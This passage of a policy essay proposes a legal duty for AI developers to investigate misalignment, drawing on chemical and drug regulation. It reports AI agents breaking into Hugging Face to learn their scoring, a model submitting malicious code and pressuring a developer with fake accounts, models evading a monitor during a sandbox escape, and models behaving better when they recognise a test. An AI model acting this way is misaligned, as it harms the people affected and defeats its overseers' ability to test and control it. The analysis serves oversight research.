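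The second check matters more for misalignment. A licensed verification organisation would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would also examine models the developer uses internally. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit the findings first. The government could learn of a worrying internal test result through these reports even when the developer had no duty to file an incident report.

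The Under Secretary could also require an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or follow up on an incident. This resembles an EPA test order under the 2016 amendments, because the government would not first have to show that the model was dangerous. But the order would require an assessment of the company's safeguards, and the assessor would choose most of the methods.

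After a bad assessment, the developer would have to say what it intends to do about each recommendation, and the assessor would then say whether that was enough. The bill's weak point is that it fines developers for not responding but does not clearly fine them for refusing to fix the problem, although regulations might. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The first suspension could last 45 days.

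Each violation of the reporting duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one, as under section 8(e). In return, developers would get one set of rules, because the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets and lists no protection for whistleblowers.

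### A narrower bill and a broader proposal

In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which contains only a duty to report. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) says developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about listed incidents. These include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine its operator's control. For the most serious threats, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours.

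The bill covers attempts, so it could apply to more misbehaviour than SB 53 does. If it also covers attempts during tests, a company could avoid having to report by running fewer tests, and would still comply if it never looked for misalignment. Moran hopes a narrow bill will win support from both parties more easily than a broad one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for legislation that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government block dangerous training. He also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, though he does not support a general pause.

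This would create a duty to test, but developers would have to look for misalignment only if the required assessments covered it. Evaluators inside the company might matter more than any reporting deadline, because they could see a worrying result when it appeared, and less would depend on the company deciding whether it was serious enough to report.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The objection has some force, since Anthropic can afford outside testing more easily than a new competitor can. But it applies mainly to imposing expensive duties on small companies, which legislators can avoid with size thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act. It does not answer the argument that developers have too little reason to look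 for problems in their models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

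This was a loss of control in the ordinary sense of the words, and the agents pursued an aim that OpenAI had not given them. The reporting rules would have treated it very differently:

| Rule | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably none |
| New York RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Probably none |
| EU code of practice | Five days, if it covered the models in the test |
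| FRONTIER Act, if it had been law | 72 hours, probably as a loss of control |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, if it had been law | Seven days, probably as evasion of oversight |

SB 53 did not cover the case because nobody was hurt. The best argument for requiring a report would have been that the agents deceived OpenAI. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the law's exemption for tests designed to elicit deception might not have applied. But the law would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, and in a way that demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply and that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind it, considered this a mistake. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*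 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

It is unclear whether OpenAI made a formal report to any authority in July. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so OpenAI could have filed one voluntarily without outsiders knowing. Hugging Face, the victim, told the public first, and OpenAI published its own account five days later. Congress had heard the news by July 23. Representative Erin Houchin mentioned an escape from a developer's test environment in a statement that the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published with the FRONTIER Act.

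Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by the beginning of October. On November 16 the state sued under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give details of all the incidents. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state said OpenAI handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages.

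These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If the figure is right, SB 53 did not require those losses of control to be reported unless someone died or was injured. The state learned of them only because it investigated a break-in that the victim had made public, much as EPA learned of DuPont's data from an opposing lawyer. The FRONTIER Act might have required a report of each within 72 hours.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

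People outside the company could see the break-in, but misalignment that has not yet caused an incident is harder to establish, even for a reviewer with access to confidential material. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, METR assessed that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

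METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than a reader of that version would think. An outsider could therefore check whether the published evidence was representative and whether the conclusion was right for the reasons the company gave.

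METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in the models, and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Part of the difficulty is that tests for misalignment may not measure what they are meant to, and better access to a company's files does not settle whether they do.

The auditors that Illinois will require have an easier job, because they can check from a company's records whether it followed its plan. The assessors in the FRONTIER Act would face METR's question. They would have to sign a statement that their report was accurate and omitted nothing material, but they could also describe the limits of what they could assess. If an assessor found the risk acceptable mainly because a model was too weak to do much damage, that finding would hold only until the developer had a stronger model. The bill partly addresses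 this by requiring assessors to tell the government within seven days of determining that an earlier finding is no longer valid.

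## Designing a duty to investigate misalignment

A law that required developers to investigate misalignment would have to settle the same practical questions as the laws on chemicals and drugs. The table compares six of the existing duties. The two FDA percentages exclude studies that were not yet due to start.

| | TSCA test orders | Substantial-risk notices | FDA safety studies | Accelerated approval trials | Pesticide data call-ins | REACH |
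|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | EPA needs data for a risk evaluation or similar task | Company obtains evidence of a substantial risk | Signs of a serious risk | Approval on an early indicator of benefit | EPA needs data to support a registration | One tonne a year |
| Who must act first | EPA | Company | FDA | Company | EPA | Company |
| Who chooses the method | EPA | Nobody, as the duty involves no test | Company, to answer FDA's question | Company and FDA | EPA | The regulation, unless the company justifies an exception |
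| Deadline | Date in the order | 30 days | Dates the company proposes | Dates set around approval | Date in the notice | Before sale |
| Consequence of silence | Penalties, if EPA pursues them | Daily penalties, if EPA finds out | Fines or a shipping ban, with no known fine | Withdrawal, if FDA starts proceedings | Suspension, if EPA starts proceedings | No registration, so no sales |
| Who reads the results | EPA | EPA, and the public through a database | FDA | FDA | EPA | ECHA, which checks the quality of a selection |
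| Record | 22 orders on 14 chemicals | Over 3,000 notices overdue for review by 2025 | 40% off schedule | 23% off schedule | Key study on Dacthal over six years late | Over 20,000 substances, but many poor files |

In five of the six cases, a company that stays silent faces consequences only if an agency notices and acts. The exception is REACH, which bars a company from selling a chemical until it files the required information.

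### Seven design choices

In the list below, "shown" means that a regulator has tried the design choice or its opposite and the result is on record. "Inferred" means that nobody has tested the choice, and the case for it rests on companies' incentives or on a difference between models and chemicals.

1. A trigger that needs no proof of harm (shown). EPA obtained results for very few chemicals under TSCA's old triggers, while REACH's tonnage trigger covers every substance above the line. The AI equivalent is a threshold of computing power, which the EU and California already use. A low trigger is not enough, though, since EPA has had one since 2016 and has issued few orders.
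2. A duty to test joined to the duty to report (inferred). Every result of a compulsory investigation should go to the regulator, including deception that the testers set out to provoke. California exempts such deception from incident reports, which protects companies that test voluntarily. Once testing is compulsory, a company can't avoid reports by testing less, so the exemption loses most of its purpose.
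3. Published reasons (shown) and published methods (inferred). EPA lost most of *Vinyl Institute* because it had kept its reasons in internal files. Methods are harder, because a developer could train a model to pass a test whose details it knew. The regulator should publish the type of test and how it will judge the results, but keep the individual scenarios secret.
4. Milestones tied to training, internal use and release (inferred). The nearest evidence is the faster progress of cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials were already running at approval. With a calendar date alone, a developer could put the model to work before the results arrived.
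5. A consequence that follows automatically from missing data (shown). Dacthal stayed on sale for years while a key study was overdue. REACH avoids this problem, at the price of poor files.
6. Funded staff to read the results (shown). EPA's unread notices are the clearest case. Where the money should come from is less certain. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that FDA depends on industry fees and has to account for its budget to the companies that pay them.
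7. Public status reports that count unstarted work separately (shown). Pending studies make FDA's on-schedule rate look much better than it is. The regulator should also follow all the orders from a given year, as FDA's figures for 2018 do. That publicity would make developers work faster is only an inference.

### AISI's investigation of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has already carried out the kind of investigation such a law might order. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking ability of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, by having them try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of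 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real developer's software project, created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that belief mattered by going back to the point just before the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The investigators inserted into this summary as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the developer.

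After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

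A set of direct questions would therefore have made Mythos 5 look much safer than it was. An order has to require tests of what a model does during long tasks as well as how it answers questions. Researchers can also rerun a model from an earlier point with one fact changed, which toxicologists can't do with a rat that has fallen ill.

AISI had access that a law would need to guarantee. It could read the models' full written reasoning and run the models without the filters that normally block hacking. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could see the unredacted records of the incident, and a larger group saw redacted ones. Anthropic published its own analysis, and AISI gave METR access for an independent review. All of this depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

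### An invented order

The company, model and figures in this example are invented. Larkfield is in the last stage of training a model called Tern 4. It plans to let the model change the code it uses to train and monitor its systems, and then to sell it. By law, the regulator may order an investigation of any model above a computing threshold when it needs the results to judge the developer's safeguards. Its order has six clauses:

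1. Need. Larkfield has tested Tern 4 with direct questions and short tasks, but will use it for tasks that last many hours. The regulator has also read Larkfield's tests of Tern 3. They do not fill the gap, because Larkfield has trained Tern 4 by a different method.
2. Tests. In the first tier, investigators run 1,000 long simulated tasks in which Tern 4 could hide a mistake, evade monitoring or exceed its instructions. They ask it separately whether such acts would be acceptable, and search the records of its use so far. If they find misbehaviour, or signs that the model often recognises the tests, they go on to a second tier. There they rerun tasks with changed facts, with and without a statement that the task is a test, and study the model's internals.
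3. Access. Five outside investigators receive the model without its misuse filters, its full written reasoning, its internals and the unredacted records. They work on isolated computers with no internet connection.
4. Cost. Eight people for three months at $40,000 a month each cost $0.96 million. Computing costs $1.5 million and outside review $0.5 million, so the total is about $3 million.
5. Deadlines. Larkfield must report on the first tier before Tern 4 may change any training or monitoring code, and on the whole investigation before release. The regulator expects this to take 45 and 90 days. Larkfield has ten days to submit existing studies or show that a test cannot work.
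6. Default. Without a complete report, Tern 4 may not pass the next milestone, and the regulator need not take any further decision. Once it has a report, the regulator has 21 days to say whether it is complete. If the regulator misses that date, Larkfield may proceed, and the regulator must publish the fact that nobody checked the report.

If Larkfield expects Tern 4 to earn $200 million a month, the investigation costs less than half a day's revenue. A fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation in California, would equal less than four hours' revenue. A month's delay would cost $200 million, so the default clause gives Larkfield a much stronger reason to finish the investigation than any fine in current state laws.

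The delay also gives Larkfield a strong reason to file a hasty report, so the order should include a control. Before the investigation, a separate team trains a copy of the model to pursue a hidden aim, and the investigators try to find it using the same methods they will use on Tern 4. If they fail, a clean result for Tern 4 is little evidence that it has no hidden aim. The control would add to the cost and might take several weeks, but it would let the regulator tell a serious investigation from a superficial one.

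The second half of the default clause is a compromise. If a model were blocked whenever the regulator failed to respond, a staff shortage would effectively ban models without anyone having planned it. Letting the model proceed risks repeating what happened with EPA's unread notices, although the public would know about it.

#### Checking the order against *Vinyl Institute*

The court based its requirements on TSCA, and an AI law could set different ones. The court's requirements are still a useful test of whether an order would survive a legal challenge.

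| What the court examined | The Tern 4 order | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the existing data | Names the earlier tests and explains why they are insufficient | Pass |
| Alternatives to animal tests (here, to intrusive access) | Does not explain why outsiders need the model's internals | Fail |
| Testing in tiers | Starts with a screen and sets conditions for going further | Pass |
| An order instead of a general rule | Does not give a reason, but speed would be enough | Pass after a small change |
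| Exposure before testing | Describes the planned use, with no need to prove harm | Pass |
| Cost and laboratory capacity | Itemises the cost, but not whether five qualified investigators are available | Fail |

The regulator could correct the first failure with a few sentences, for example by explaining that written reasoning alone does not always reveal whether a model has recognised a test. The second might be a real obstacle, because few people can do this work and most of the largest developers would want them at the same time.

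EPA did not have to keep test scenarios secret. An AI regulator that withheld part of its test could lose in court, as EPA did over its unpublished reasons. The law would have to allow a sealed annex that the developer's lawyers and the judges could read. It should also keep the order in force while a court reviews it, as pesticide law did for the emergency suspension of Dacthal. *Vinyl Institute* took just over two years, longer than Larkfield is likely to sell Tern 4.

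#### Studies that take years and models that last months

The opioid studies took nearly 12 years to lead to new labels. AISI published its investigation on October 23, 2026, less than three months after the incident. AISI did not have to recruit patients or wait for an illness to develop, and investigators can run many copies of a model at once. But even this investigation was slow compared with the pace of new models. AISI's experiments already included a successor, Mythos 5.1, and by mid-November Anthropic had published its safety report on Mythos 5.2.

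Suppose an investigation takes 90 days and the developer replaces the model 120 days after release. If the investigation starts on the day of release, the developer has only 30 days to use the results before replacing the model. Starting 60 days earlier increases that to 90 days. This is why the Tern 4 order takes effect during training.

A developer should not be able to end an order by replacing the model. The duty could extend to the successor model unless the developer shows that the old questions no longer apply, much as a TSCA test order binds a company that buys the original recipient. But defining a successor is difficult. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that further training, or new software around a model, can change its risks without creating an obviously new product. EPA's grouping of PFAS by structure is a partial precedent, but researchers know much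 more about which similarities matter among chemicals than among AI models.

### What tests for misalignment can't establish

#### No agreed assay

For acute poisons, EPA can rely on the dose that kills half the animals in a test. Misalignment has no comparable measure, and a test's result can depend on how a question is worded. In AISI's experiment, six models attacked despite saying that the attack would cause real harm. When the investigators asked only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

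A model may also refuse the task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by any of four models, but two of them frequently refused to take part. A refusal may be good behaviour, but it leaves investigators without evidence of how the model would have done the work.

#### Models that recognise tests

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Unlike a rat in a chemical test, a model could change its response because it recognises that it is being tested.

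A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so the figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results were wrong. Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect in its study of Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, it found that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

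One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The author calls the work tentative, and it used a single artificial task, but the Tern 4 order includes the comparison because it is inexpensive to run.

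Asking the model whether it has recognised a test is not enough. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.3. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones, and they correctly identified existing safety tests as tests. A regulator could use such a classifier to reject unrealistic scenarios before an investigation begins. But the classifier would show only that the model represents the difference internally, not what it does with that information.

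A law needs a rule for tests that give no usable result. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the Mythos 5 experiment because the model recognised the simulation too often for the conclusions to be reliable, although it did test the model in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. If an inconclusive investigation counts as a complete report, developers benefit from models that are hard to test. But if it blocks release indefinitely, a developer could lose its product because no good enough test exists yet. A reasonable middle course would be to allow release with tighter limits on what the model can do unsupervised, and to require a second attempt by a set date.

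#### What a clean result proves

If investigators see no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 1,000 runs in the Tern 4 order, that limit is 0.3%. If customers gave Tern 4 a million similar tasks a day, up to 3,000 of them could go wrong.

Now suppose that a misaligned model considers in 96% of runs that it might be in a test, and behaves well whenever it does. Only 40 of the 1,000 runs then provide any evidence, and the limit rises to 3/40, or 7.5%. To get back to 0.3%, the investigators would need 25,000 runs. This is a worst case, but it shows why making runs more realistic helps more than adding runs.

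Searching records of real use avoids some of these problems, but it can miss incidents if it doesn't cover all the records. Anthropic's first scan for security incidents covered about 141,000 records in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of records containing a fourth. The company discovered the missing set while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a preliminary scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The case is modest evidence for a duty to hand over records, because preparing them for an outsider led the company to check what it had missed.

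Bad test results are more informative than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its situation as a simulation, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated. Under the law, a bad result should therefore lead to further tests or restrictions. A clean result should allow the developer to proceed, but it should not serve as a certificate of alignment to show customers or a court.

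#### Tests that stop working

AISI expected oversight to become harder. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how audits, monitoring and investigations might become less reliable. By December, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

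One of these properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, so investigators can read it. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated isolated environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

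A test method written into a statute could therefore be useless within a year or two. The law should state the question that tests must answer and let the regulator revise the methods, with a new control each time to confirm that they still find hidden aims.

#### Expertise inside the companies

Regulators know less about the models than developers do and have much less money. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI regulation with banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

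AISI's work shows that a government body can build the necessary expertise, at least if a developer cooperates. It also shows that testing can be dangerous. The incident happened because AISI had let models with hacking skills reach the open internet, and AISI has since strengthened its security and monitoring. A law that led to more such tests would also have to regulate the testers' security.

### Would FDA-style regulation fit AI?

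Carpenter and Ezell mainly question the use of approval regulation for AI. Under approval regulation, a company must test a product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may go further. They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that AI largely lacks. A drug is an identifiable product, and regulators know most of the ways it can cause harm. Regulators can also observe whether a company has run a trial, and outsiders such as doctors and insurers help enforce the rules. Carpenter and Ezell consider the greatest obstacles for frontier AI to be enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

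They also doubt that testers will think of the right scenarios. Banks underwent stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A list of 1,000 tasks for Tern 4 could also omit a scenario that matters.

These are good arguments against having a regulator certify that a model is safe. They are weaker against an order to investigate, because the regulator can require a developer to look for misalignment without deciding what level of risk is acceptable. This makes the duty easier to administer than certification but less protective, since Larkfield could release Tern 4 after a worrying result unless another law prevented it. The regulator would still have to judge whether the investigation was adequate, so Carpenter and Ezell's concern about measurement still applies.

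Carpenter and Ezell do not regard the obstacles as permanent. The US drug law of 1906 gave the government no power to block a new drug. The law began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after pharmacology and statistics had advanced. On this view, early investigation orders could produce the evidence needed to decide whether requiring approval makes sense. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that society may not recover from the worst outcomes well enough to learn from them.

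#### The case for FDA-style powers

AI Now, a research institute that is critical of the technology industry, draws a more favourable lesson from the FDA. It argues that a regulator has most power before a product reaches the market, when the company needs something from it, and that this power drops sharply afterwards. A study of drugs approved in 2008, which Carpenter and Ezell cite, supports this argument. It found that after five years companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies (31%).

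AI Now also values the FDA as a source of knowledge, citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This is probably the best argument for a duty to investigate misalignment, because it doesn't require reliable tests at the start. If developers must show that their methods can find a hidden aim, they have a commercial reason to improve those methods.

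But AI Now does not endorse a new agency, and it thinks FDA's approach suits particular applications better than the general-purpose models underneath them. Nobody can list in advance every harm that a general-purpose model might cause. For those models, AI Now suggests looking to financial regulation, which addresses risks across a whole system. AI Now's objection is less serious for an investigation of misalignment, which has a narrower scope. Such an investigation also has to examine the general-purpose model, since the same tendency to evade oversight could appear in many applications.

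Waiting until market entry is also too late for some of the risk. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much danger, whereas somebody could steal an unreleased model. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn that companies may also use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, out of regulators' sight. These risks are the reason for the first milestone in the Tern 4 order.

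#### Transparency first

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report preceded California's law, take no position on any particular bill. They put transparency first, because much of what the public needs to know is already in companies' files and costs little to share. They add that outside evaluation brings more people, more varied expertise and greater independence. Some outside evaluation needs no government order. Developers' terms of service often threaten to ban researchers who test safety, and a legal safe harbour would remove that threat.

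These measures are cheaper than investigation orders and could start sooner. But as the report recognises, developers can disclose only what they know. It also discusses the worry that disclosure may become "transparency washing", in which companies publish a lot but change little. If a company has not looked for misalignment, a transparency law can at best get it to admit this, which would help a regulator decide where to send its first orders.

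The report cites US pesticide regulation as a good balance between safety and economic benefit. The Dacthal case suggests this balance depends heavily on whether the agency enforces its own deadlines.

#### Box-ticking, too many reports and slower research

Kierans and colleagues support more documentation but warn about how companies produce it. They cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. A fixed list of misalignment tests could likewise let developers comply while overlooking problems. The regulator could reserve part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for whatever the outside investigators think is worth pursuing. This would make results harder to compare between developers, but finding a problem nobody had listed is more valuable than comparison.

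Gailmard and colleagues argue that broad or vague reporting duties discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the agency with poor data, and they recommend compulsory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events. This is sound advice for incident reports. Investigation reports are less likely to overwhelm a regulator, because there are few frontier developers. If ten developers each produced four covered models a year, and a proper review took one person three months, the regulator would need ten reviewers. The regulator could not keep up if developers sent raw records instead of reports, since Anthropic's search alone covered 481 million records.

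The objection that the duty would slow research is harder to dismiss. A 90-day investigation that began 60 days before the end of training would add about 30 days to each release, and more if the second tier led to further tests. Small developers would find this harder than large ones, although a computing threshold would exempt most of them. The duty would also slow safety research, because the people who can carry out these investigations are the same people who invent better ways to detect misalignment, and routine compliance would take time away from that work.

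The regulator could limit these costs by starting with a few orders a year, for the models that developers trust with the most sensitive internal work. It could publish how long each investigation took, what it cost and whether it passed its control. Congress could let the power expire after five years unless the results justified renewing it.
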